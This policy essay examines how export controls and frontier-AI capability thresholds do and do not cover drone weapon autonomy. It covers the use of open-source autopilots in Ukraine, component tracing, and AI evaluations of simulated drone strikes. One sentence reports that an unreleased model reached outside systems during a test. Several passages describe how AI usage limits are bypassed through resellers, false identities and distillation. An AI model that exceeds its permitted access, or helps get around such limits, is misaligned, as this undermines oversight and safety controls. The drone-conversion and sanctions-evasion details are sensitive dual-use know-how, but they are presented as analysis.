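Terminal guidance covers only the end of the flight. Until then, many drones rely on free software written by volunteers to stay level and on course. ArduPilot, the best-known example, began as a hobby project in 2007, when co-founder Chris Anderson built an early prototype from a Lego robotics kit. It can fly an aircraft between points on a map, the ability that put a drone on export lists until they were revised in December 2014.

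On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that agents had hidden in the roofs of dummy wooden houses. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, which had already been used in the war. The SBU claimed to have struck 41 aircraft, but independent assessments had identified only about a dozen when Lawfare reported on the attack soon afterwards.

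Two of ArduPilot's creators reacted publicly with surprise. Jason Short wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots" (quoted in Hamill, 2025, *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield*). Anderson called it "crazy" that ArduPilot was destroying large parts of the Russian air force 18 years after he helped start it, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*.

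ArduPilot's code of conduct for developers forbids changing the code to support weapons, and forbids knowingly designing, testing or using weaponized systems that run it. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases*, a team member called military use regrettable and explained that the developers had voted years earlier to keep the project out of weapons. When a user in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW* asked about resistance to jamming in Ukraine, a developer declined to discuss military matters, and the user doubted that Russians would struggle with the moral dilemma.

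The rule binds people who want to take part in the project. Maintainers can reject an offending contribution and exclude its author, but anybody can download the software without joining. Suppliers of autopilot hardware have slightly more control, because somebody has to ship it. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bars sales of the company's autopilots for use in weapons or military drones, and bars all sales to Russia and several other embargoed countries. Like government end-use controls, this private one depends on buyers being honest.

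### The step from civilian to weapon

Explosive charges turned civilian drones into weapons years before terminal guidance became common. Nearly all the drones Ukraine built in 2024 had no AI enhancement. A rule that defined weaponizable drones by their autonomy would not have covered almost the entire arsenal.

A terminal-guidance kit turns an armed drone that needs a pilot throughout the attack into one that needs a pilot only to choose the target. Object tracking is ordinary civilian technology, and guidance available in 2024 was "often based on commercial technologies" that predated the war, according to a source quoted by The Christian Science Monitor. The military addition is an instruction to keep closing in on the target after the signal is lost, whereas a civilian drone that loses its link normally stops or flies home. Regulators could define that difference in a rule, but the owner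 of an open-source autopilot can change the behavior in software.

A limit on tracking range could distinguish a camera drone that follows its owner from a few metres away from a kit that locks on from hundreds, but range depends heavily on the camera. CSIS reported that Ukrainian systems had gone from recognising targets at 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would show a truck as clearly at 1,000 metres as the old one did at 500, and surveyors and film crews buy such cameras for their work. A 300-metre limit would also have allowed Last Mile's moving-target mode, which works at 150 metres.

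The rules on military design cover the finished kits, because the makers of the TFL-1 and Last Mile developed and advertise them for strike drones. A firm in a country that applies Wassenaar's munitions list would need a licence to sell them abroad. Such a rule could not have stopped Ukraine or Russia from building kits for their own drones at home with a hobby computer and public software. It could matter more for buyers who lack engineers, because a ready-to-fit kit spares them most of the slowest part of the work, which was making the software, camera and airframe function together. Makers also have their own reasons to restrict the finished product. According to Velhan, the TFL-1 will not run on Russian drones, even after capture. CSIS found that encryption slows copying much more than hardware design does, because an enemy can replicate the hardware in weeks.

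The Hornet goes further than the kits. Ukraine's policy requires a human to make any decision to strike, and Horowitz and colleagues confirm that the TFL-1 acts only after a person has chosen the target. A Russian military blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, described Hornets that fly low along roads, identify a vehicle and attack it. A witness on the ground can't see whether an operator approved the target over a radio link. If no operator did, the Hornet was an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive, while the UN text would cover any armed drone able to make that choice itself. Neither definition would have covered the hand-flown FPV drones that did most of the damage before the Hornet.

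## Trade evidence: traced components and the controls meant to stop them

Ukraine and Russia assemble most of their small strike drones at home, but largely from foreign parts. Many of those parts carry a maker's name, a model number and a production date, and these marks often survive a crash. Investigators can use the marks to find out who sold a part, when, and whether any export control applied at the time.

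### How investigators trace a part

*Russia develops guidance modules for air-dropped munitions* (2023) is one of many field reports from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation. CAR's teams photograph a weapon, record the markings on each part and enter them in a database. They then ask the manufacturer who bought the part. The manufacturer usually names a distributor, the distributor names its own customer, and the investigators follow the chain until a company can't or won't answer. Hayes (2025) reports that they sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. That report, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, was produced jointly with CAR and draws on more than 12,000 recorded components.

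Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, GUR, catalogs the components it has found on a website called War & Sanctions, where visitors can rotate a 3D model of a drone and read the maker's name on each chip (DroneXL, 2026). The site listed 5,534 components in March 2026 and 6,377 by mid-November, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, a lawyer's review of the evidence (Jackson, 2026).

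Neither collection is a random sample. CAR examines only some of the wreckage, and its condition varies. A drone that explodes on its target leaves less to examine than one that jamming brought down, so weapons that failed are probably overrepresented. GUR works for one side in the war and chooses what to publish. The name on a chip identifies the company that designed it, which may have hired a factory in another country to make it, and some names are counterfeit. The biggest gap is that nobody can tell from wreckage how many shipments the controls stopped, because it contains only parts that got through.

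### Were the parts above or below a threshold?

CAR identified the makers of more than 1,400 components from 20 Shahed-136 drones, the Iranian long-range design that Russia also builds as the Geran-2. All but 15 were foreign. Manufacturers and governments often told CAR that the parts they had sold were not subject to export controls at the time. One European firm, whose signal relay turned up in a North Korean missile, explained that many civilian industries use the relay, several distributors sell it, and individual relays have no serial numbers.

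A few parts illustrate where the thresholds lay. The classifications combine each product's published performance with the control lists.

| Part | Where investigators found it | Ordinary use | Position when sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | V2U and Shahed drones, S-71M cruise missile | Robots, factory cameras | Below the American thresholds for AI chips |
| Orange Pi 5 computer | FPV drone | Hobby electronics | Far below the same thresholds |
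| Murata motion-sensor module | Shahed carrying anti-aircraft missiles | Self-driving and driver assistance | Almost certainly below Wassenaar's gyroscope threshold |
| Radio with a range of up to 40 km | Reconnaissance drone | Long-range model aircraft | Below China's 50 km threshold |
| Anti-jamming antenna from the Chinese firm Harxon | Geran drones | Surveying, farm machinery | Wassenaar controls receivers with adaptive antennas, but China isn't a member |

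The Murata module came on the market at the end of 2024, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR) had found it in a Russian drone by January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement controls gyroscopes whose drift stays below half a degree per hour over a month, which is far more stability than a car needs. A Russian reconnaissance drone, which Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone* describes as made entirely of Chinese parts, carried a Chinese copy of an Australian radio.

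The guidance modules on Russian glide bombs are an example of composition. CAR took apart two UMPK kits, which clamp onto an old unguided bomb and add wings, steering motors, a motion sensor and a satellite-navigation unit called Kometa. Ukrainian officers told CAR that the kit adds up to 35–40 km to the bomb's range. CAR had already found the Kometa in three types of Russian drone. Somebody had ground off the markings on chips and motors in both kits, presumably to stop investigators from asking the makers who bought them.

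### Jetson boards

Nvidia's Jetson boards have drawn the most attention because they run image-recognition networks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identified one in the Lancet. GUR's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) records an upgraded Shahed with a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a version that students and hobbyists buy. Russia's V2U drone runs on a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the V2U has only one GPS module and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

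American controls on AI chips score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The lowest threshold is 1,600. Nvidia advertised the Jetson Orin NX in the S-71M missile at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 800. Officials designed the threshold to restrict the training of very large models, so a robot's computer predictably falls below it. Lowering it to 800 would cover that board but hurt companies that make warehouse robots. It would still miss the computer in the captured FPV drone, which Militarnyi identified as an Orange Pi 5 with a Chinese Rockchip processor. The processor's AI unit performs about 6 trillion operations a second, for a score of 48, while recent smartphones score several times higher.

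Nvidia stopped selling to Russia about a year before the Orin NX reached the market, so the missile's board must have reached Russia through a third party. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

Nine component records on the War & Sanctions site list Nvidia as the manufacturer. Jackson rightly warns that the records are not a count of weapons, and that a board's presence doesn't prove that software chose the target. Proving that takes evidence about the software and the people in command. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that investigators had concluded that software chose targets for Russian Molniya drones, one of which Ukrainian officials linked to a strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station.

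### China's thresholds and its ban on military use

China supplies most of the parts that don't carry a Western brand. In September 2023 its commerce ministry introduced controls on drones and parts. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, soon reported a shortage in Russia, according to Charter 97's *China Has Cut Off Drone Supplies To Russia*. Traders could no longer get drones that weighed 4 kg or more, or drones with a maximum take-off weight of 7 kg that flew for more than 30 minutes.

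China's commerce ministry revised the rules, effective September 1, 2024. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reported that it lifted temporary controls on some consumer drones and added controls on precise motion sensors. The ministry also prohibited exporters from selling any unlisted civilian drone that they know, or should know, is for military use. The component thresholds, taken from the summary in Thomson Reuters' *China*, are listed below with an alternative that a small strike drone could use.

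| Item | Needs a licence if | Unlisted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Each pixel covers an angle under 2.5 milliradians | A coarser camera |
| Aircraft engine | Continuous power exceeds 16 kW | Electric motors of a kilowatt or so |
| Radio link | It sends video over 50 km or controls more than ten aircraft | A radio with a shorter range |
| Motion-sensor unit | Heading error is under 2 degrees and tilt error under 0.5 | A cheaper unit that a camera corrects |
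| Target-marking laser | Pulses exceed 80 millijoules and the beam spreads by less than 0.3 milliradians | None needed with camera guidance |
| Imaging radar | It sees beyond 5 km in fine detail | None needed with camera guidance |

The laser threshold separates civilian from weapons uses well. A beam that spreads by 0.3 milliradians is only about 30 cm wide after a kilometre, and a surveyor's laser scanner uses far weaker pulses. The engine threshold covers the Shahed's piston engine, which produces about 37 kW, but not an FPV drone's motors.

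The thermal-camera threshold is stricter than Wassenaar's limit of nine images a second. The 640-pixel camera described earlier needs a licence because each pixel covers about 1.3 milliradians. A camera with 256 pixels across the same view covers about 3.2 milliradians per pixel and doesn't need one, whatever its frame rate. However, it shows a truck 150 metres away as 12 pixels long instead of 31. The rule therefore limits a night weapon, but fire brigades and roof inspectors also want the sharper picture.

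Most parts that FPV factories buy in bulk are not on the list. China Tech Bite's *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* (2026) notes that ordinary batteries, low-power motors, standard cameras and short-range video links are usually not listed, and that popular DJI models such as the Mavic 3 Pro generally fall outside the entry for complete drones. In August 2026 that entry still had the old one-hour endurance criterion, so China presumably adopted the three-hour threshold later in the year. China relies on its ban on military use for everything below the thresholds.

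### How the Chinese controls affected each side

The military-use ban legally applies to Russia and Ukraine alike, but Ukraine seems to have lost more in practice. *Ukraine's war of drones runs into an obstacle*, a 2023 New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald, put Chinese companies' direct drone sales to Ukraine at just over $200,000 for that year. Chinese firms that still sold to Ukrainians often insisted on using chains of intermediaries like the ones Russia used to avoid Western controls.

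Purchases continued through these longer routes. Almost 97 percent of Ukrainian drone makers named China as a primary source of imports, according to a report cited by FDD (2025), an American think tank. China supplied 97 percent of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value in the first year of the war and still supplied 89 percent in the first half of 2024.

Supply pressure was sharpest for parts that no performance threshold covered. In late 2024, Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers cut or stopped deliveries to the United States and Europe. Prices soared, according to UNITED24 Media's *China Restricts Drone Supplies Critical to Ukraine's Defense* (2024), and Western drone makers looked for other suppliers. Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route after flooding Russia* later cited a German report that China was also blocking parts that reached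 Ukraine through other European countries. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian firms have begun making some of their own cameras, but motors are harder to replace because China dominates production of their magnets.

Meanwhile, RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, found that the flow of parts to Russia was growing. For Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026), investigators posed as a Russian client and told Chinese manufacturers that they wanted controlled components for military production. A ban on military use relies on sellers to ask what the parts are for, but several of these manufacturers were willing to sell after being told.

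In 2026 the Chinese government tightened export paperwork and added restrictions on particular buyers. Since June 30, exporters of drones and related goods have had to state whether an item is controlled, give its control code, name the foreign recipient and attach the contract and technical documents. Online sellers must now give the full ten-digit product code instead of a simplified four-digit one (Jp¥online's *China Tightens Export Declarations on Machine Tools and Drones From June 30* (2026)). The requirements also cover goods that merely resemble controlled ones (MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026)). In June the government banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal (Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). In August it ordered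 strict case-by-case review of listed drone goods bound for the United States (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)).

### A list that ignores performance

For Russia, Western governments use a list that identifies goods by customs code rather than by performance. The Common High Priority List, which the G7 countries and the EU updated in February 2024, ranks goods under 50 international customs codes in four tiers by their importance to Russian weapons. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which Russia struggles to make. Sanctions restrict exports of the listed goods to Russia, and governments ask exporters to look closely at buyers elsewhere who might pass them on.

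CAR compared the list with parts from Shahed-type drones, a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile and a North Korean ballistic missile, and found that it covered more than 90 percent of the components. Tier 1 alone covered more than a quarter of the Shahed parts and about 40 percent of the Kh-69's. No performance threshold covers nearly as large a share. The coverage is high partly because officials based the list on what investigators had found in Russian weapons.

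Firms also can't engineer around a code. A firm can stay under an endurance threshold by fitting a smaller battery, but a processor falls under the same code at any speed. The codes are coarse, however. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers for both washing machines and missiles, and trade statistics can't distinguish them, so a jump in exports under that code from Hong Kong to Russia might mean more of either product.

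The list therefore works well for choosing which parts to restrict, where thresholds fail, but stopping the trade in those parts is harder. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, most of them on American and EU sanctions lists, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). More than 300 companies supplied them, most only once. Nearly 80 of the suppliers later came under sanctions (UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026)), but sanctioning a company that has already made its only delivery achieves little.

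### A Finnish case on paper

One of the intermediaries in Yle's investigation was Luminor, registered in Vantaa, near Helsinki. Prosecutors have charged its chief executive with violating sanctions. Luminor appears to be one of two firms, both run by the same person, that Finnish customs began investigating in 2023. According to Meduza's *Finnish authorities launch investigation into companies suspected of supplying drones to Russia* (2023), officials suspected the two firms of sending Russia at least 30 shipments, including about 3,500 drones worth just over €2 million, more than €600,000 of microcontrollers and other chips, and anti-drone equipment. The drones averaged roughly €570 each, the price of a consumer model. An endurance threshold would have done little to stop drones that cheap, but a rule based on destination covered them all.

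Customs records for Nvidia goods list the buyer as Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor supplied it at least once. Papers for another delivery to Mayak, from Türkiye, list a second Finnish firm as the logistics intermediary. That firm's owner denies breaking any sanctions and points out that customs officers in EU countries cleared every shipment. The denial may be sincere, and the clearances show a weakness in the system. Each company completes the papers for its own leg of the journey, and officers clear shipments by checking documents, so no one in the chain necessarily sees both the original manufacturer and the final user.

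Exporters may also falsify the description of the goods or sell through unlikely companies. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports that Harxon's anti-jamming antennas left China declared as agricultural parts, and that a shell company handled an order from an undercover journalist posing as a Russian contractor. A Finnish craft and tourism business with no record of exporting allegedly supplied Russia with €2.7 million of electronic components in 2022 and 2023 (Helsinki Times' *Finnish firm linked to Russia arms exports under criminal probe*).

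The first export document is sometimes accurate even when the goods later end up in a weapon. CAR traced two components from a North Korean missile to a European company that had legally exported them to a Hong Kong distributor. The named customers were Chinese wholesalers, one of which had attended China–North Korea trade fairs since at least 2009. The EU's catch-all rule depends mainly on arms embargoes, so it was poorly suited to cases where the user changes after export.

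### Costly disruption or tolerable detour?

Those who think the controls worked can point to KB Navis, which makes the satellite-navigation units in several Russian missiles. Its European purchases stopped immediately after February 2022. Russia also had to find hundreds of new suppliers for Nvidia goods alone, and each one adds a markup and a risk of losing the shipment. In a Kh-69 missile recovered in August 2024, Russian firms had made 29 percent of the components dated 2021 but 90 percent of those dated 2023, which suggests that sanctions pushed the missile's makers towards domestic parts. Those parts may be worse or more expensive, but further export controls cannot affect a missile that no longer needs imports.

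KB Navis replaced its European suppliers with a Chinese one, however, and parts can still reach Russian drones within months of being made. A Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a power converter made in China that January. A Geran-2 that struck Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 contained an American chip from November 2025 (UNITED24 Media's *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*). Russia's main Shahed factory built at least 4,700 drones in the first eight months of 2024, while Russian forces launched more than 4,600 in the first month and a half of 2026, according to IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026). The monthly launch rate in 2026 was about five times the factory's 2024 production rate, though launches may include drones from storage and from other factories. The rate might have been higher still without controls, but no data can show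 whether it would have been.

The evidence favours the second reading for long-range weapons, because the electronics are a small part of their price. If smuggling doubled the price of a $250 Jetson board, it would add 0.7 percent to the cost of a $35,000 Shahed (a typical outside estimate). It would add 61 percent to the cost of a $407 FPV drone, which is enough to matter, but the builders can use an Orange Pi instead. A control on the board would therefore affect only a weapon that is cheap and needs more computing power than a hobby computer provides.

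CAR's traces suggest that enforcement could raise costs more if it focused on large distributors. Hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different manufacturers, led back to a handful of them. Governments could require these firms to check their customers and record resales, whether the part is a motion sensor or a microcontroller. Hayes recommends strengthening end-use controls of this kind rather than extending the old lists. Distributors would still struggle to judge what a multipurpose chip will be used for. Hong Kong also doesn't require a company to have a physical office there, so a blacklisted buyer can return under another name.

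## Frontier models: capability thresholds and autonomous weapons

A company that rents out a general-purpose AI model, like a chip distributor, can't easily tell which customers will build weapons. The model can also write the software that turns a chip into part of a weapon. Developers have responded to dangers of this kind with frontier capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series.

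### From a named ability to a safeguard

A frontier threshold describes an ability that a model might have. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework, concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer then tests the model for the ability, for example by giving it problems that a weapon maker would have to solve, or by comparing how far novices get with and without its help.

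If the model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer applies safeguards. For this threshold, these include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

Crossing the capability threshold therefore triggers controls on who can use a model and for what, but the model can stay on the market. A vaccine researcher may still get help after an identity check, while somebody who wants to spread a disease should not. This makes the system more like licensing than a ban.

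Frontier thresholds are also less exact than those on export lists. An exporter can calculate whether a drone can fly for three hours, but "significantly help" has no unit of measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that one of its models fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. In Version 3.4, the company says it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

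The commitments have loosened too. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

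### Which dangers the frameworks name

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar list that also included harmful manipulation.

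According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act build on the companies' frameworks. The EU act has a code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document on how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

| Framework or law | Dangers it names | Conventional or autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Weapons development is an example of automated research, but the company does not evaluate it |
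| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Not tracked |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Not named |
| California's SB 53 | Help with the same four kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model, loss of control | Only indirectly, through crimes such as murder |
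| EU code of practice | The same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Not named, and the act exempts systems used only for military purposes |

Anthropic's thresholds come closest to naming autonomous weapons. One covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic evaluates its models only on AI research, because it considers this field the easiest to assess and the one that could accelerate all the others. The threshold concerns breakthroughs that would upset the balance of power between states, so a model that helped a militia fit a tracker to a camera drone would fall far below it.

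California's clause on crime applies when a frontier model, without meaningful human supervision, does something that would be murder if a person did it. That could describe an autonomous weapon, but the law exempts lawful activity by the federal government. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's standard is higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

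Small drones kill a few people at a time. Ukraine reported more than 800,000 verified drone hits in the first half of 2026, and hardly any of them would have met the frameworks' thresholds alone. There is a reasonable case for thresholds that high, since a smallpox release could kill millions and nobody could recall it, but they leave most of the killing in a modern war outside the frameworks.

The developers do forbid weapons work in their terms of service. Anthropic describes its usage policy as the way it addresses harms short of catastrophe. A usage policy applies however a model scores on tests, so it limits use rather than capability.

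### Computing power and model weights

Many rules apply to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, because a developer knows that number before anybody has tested the model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵.

Training a detector that runs on a drone takes far less computation than either threshold. A typical small detector performs about 9 billion operations to process one image, and training takes roughly three times as many per image. Three hundred passes through the 118,000 photographs of a standard public training set therefore take about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. Retraining the finished detector on a few hundred pictures of military vehicles, which was enough in the laboratory experiments, takes about 10¹⁵.

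Running such a detector also takes little computing power. The hobby computer in the captured Russian FPV drone could in theory process more than 600 images a second with one, and a small fraction of that speed would be enough. A threshold low enough to cover the detector would also cover the software that reads number plates in a car park.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) made a broader version of this criticism in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that policy had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected the military use already under way, which is finding and tracking people to attack. Computing power is a poor proxy for that ability, and a narrow model built for one military task can outperform a far larger general one. They also doubted that keeping weights secret would achieve much, since an attacker can copy much of a model's ability by collecting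 its answers.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones, so it made some allowance for foreign availability from the start. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Enforcing it would not have affected drone detectors, which fall far below the threshold and are mostly public already.

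Developers set their own limits on access to their models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in certain countries, and it keeps some of its strongest models from the general public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents how people get around such limits with resellers, false identities and stolen payment cards. It also supports the warning about copying, attributing to the Chinese firm Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 meant to train Alibaba's own models on Claude's answers. A model trained this way gains some of the original's ability without its safeguards, even though nobody has exported any weights.

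### A robot dog and a beach ball

Whether frontier models matter for weapon autonomy depends on what they add to software that is already free. In the best-known robotics experiment, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no extensive robotics experience spent a day programming four-legged robots to fetch beach balls, a task far removed from weapons. Four of them, chosen at random, had access to Claude, and the other four had only the internet.

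The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The Claude team's robot found the ball and moved it around by itself, but neither team got a robot to bring the ball back unaided. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team discarded the easiest connection method because of wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

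This was one trial with two teams, so luck could explain much of the difference. The staff also used Claude every day, and those who had to work without it said it felt strange, which probably widened the gap. The hint, however, narrowed it.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The times below are for the four tasks that both human teams had finished.

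| | Time for four tasks | Lines of code written for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball home because it couldn't nudge the ball precisely enough. Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and that the gains came from general progress. If so, a developer that tried to hold back robotics ability would have to hold back programming ability too.

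In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robots in different ways. The models did much better when they supervised an existing controller that handled balance and movement than when they controlled the robot directly. When they had to direct a simulated arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. No model could stand a simulated humanoid up from the floor. The models were also far too slow to steer moment by moment, making fewer than one decision a second when keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83.

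Drones are an easy case by this standard, because hobby autopilots already do the flying. A language model can write the tracking and guidance program beforehand, and the drone runs it on a small onboard computer without contacting the model.

### From following a person to hitting a vehicle

*Drone-Bench*, a benchmark built by the company Andon Labs in consultation with Anthropic, covers more of the autonomy stack. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the task as finding a particular person in an office from a reference photograph and following them with a small drone. Andon Labs divided this into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them. It set the pass mark at the level its own staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, reached with the help of coding models.

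Andon tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached the pass mark on every part except the map, where the highest score from any model was a little under half the pass mark. On the real drone, it spotted and followed the person better than the staff's own program did. But mistakes in the map carried over into navigation, and the model flew the drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. Its average run passed only three of the five parts, because models could do a task once about six months before they could do it reliably. The test also used one slow drone in one office, conditions very different from those on a battlefield.

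Search and rescue requires finding and following a target, which is also most of what a weapon needs to do before its final approach. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested the rest of what a weapon needs. A model had to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter and improve it by studying the results of a limited number of test flights.

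In the strike test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that someone had already marked in the first image, the same handover as with the kits in Ukraine. The simulated camera's image was 640 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, so a 4.5-metre car would cover about 10 pixels at 300 metres and 7 at 450. Ukrainian trackers also struggle with targets of that size. Another test required the model to drop weights within 5 metres of a target, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. The table gives success rates for four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

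| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 metres of a still target | About 100% | 92% | About 100% | 83% | 92% |
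| Drop within 5 metres of a target moving at 3 metres a second | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed mostly |

Dull paint cut Opus 5's strike rate to 8 percent and the other models' to zero. Camouflage, decoys and evasive driving defeated nearly every attempt. In a third test, the drone had to reach a destination while the simulation jammed or falsified its satellite signal. When the signal was jammed, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres from the destination. No model did well when the false signal drifted slowly.

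Anthropic regards these scores as a lower bound, because the models worked alone, without the internet, a human partner or real test flights. That is plausible, but the simulation also left out difficulties such as vibration, smoke and faulty parts. Each percentage for a single strike setting comes from 60 launches across only five separate attempts to write the software, so small differences between models mean little. In the weapons tests, Anthropic also didn't measure how much better people do with a model than without one. *Project Fetch* made that comparison, but it didn't involve a weapon.

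Most of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the models and campaigns for controls on advanced chips. Alarming results support its policy views but make its products look bad. Its evidence is more credible because it reported that its own model, Opus 5, performed best at simulated weapon engineering.

### Can an evaluation isolate weapon autonomy?

Suppose a developer used these tests to define a new threshold for weapon autonomy. The navigation test would be hard to defend because tunnel inspection requires the same ability. The drop test would work equally well as a measure of the ability to deliver medicine to a flooded village. Even the strike test has a civilian counterpart in landing on a moving van.

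A high score would show that a model writes good robotics software, which is what a robotics start-up would be paying for. Holding a model below the threshold would therefore mean making it worse at robotics. This is the strongest argument against a capability threshold here, and the published results support it fairly well.

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 5 at linking people's online accounts but worse at hitting vehicles. Kimi K3 flew competently with a clean satellite signal, but its performance collapsed when the signal became unreliable. These results don't support the claim that general ability determines everything. A specialised test therefore measures something a general coding score would miss, though this may be skill with drone software as a whole rather than with its military part.

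Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect reading of a frontier model might show only that it is good at programming, which wouldn't separate civilian from weaponizable autonomy.

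Better coding models also make conversion cheaper. If a model cut the cost of writing the earlier example's $90,000 add-on by nine tenths, a group with ten drones would pay $900 per drone instead of $9,000. About nine in ten of the weapon makers in the theoretical example would accept that price. The army with 10,000 drones would save only about $8 per drone. General-purpose models would remove the one obstacle that hindered small groups more than armies.

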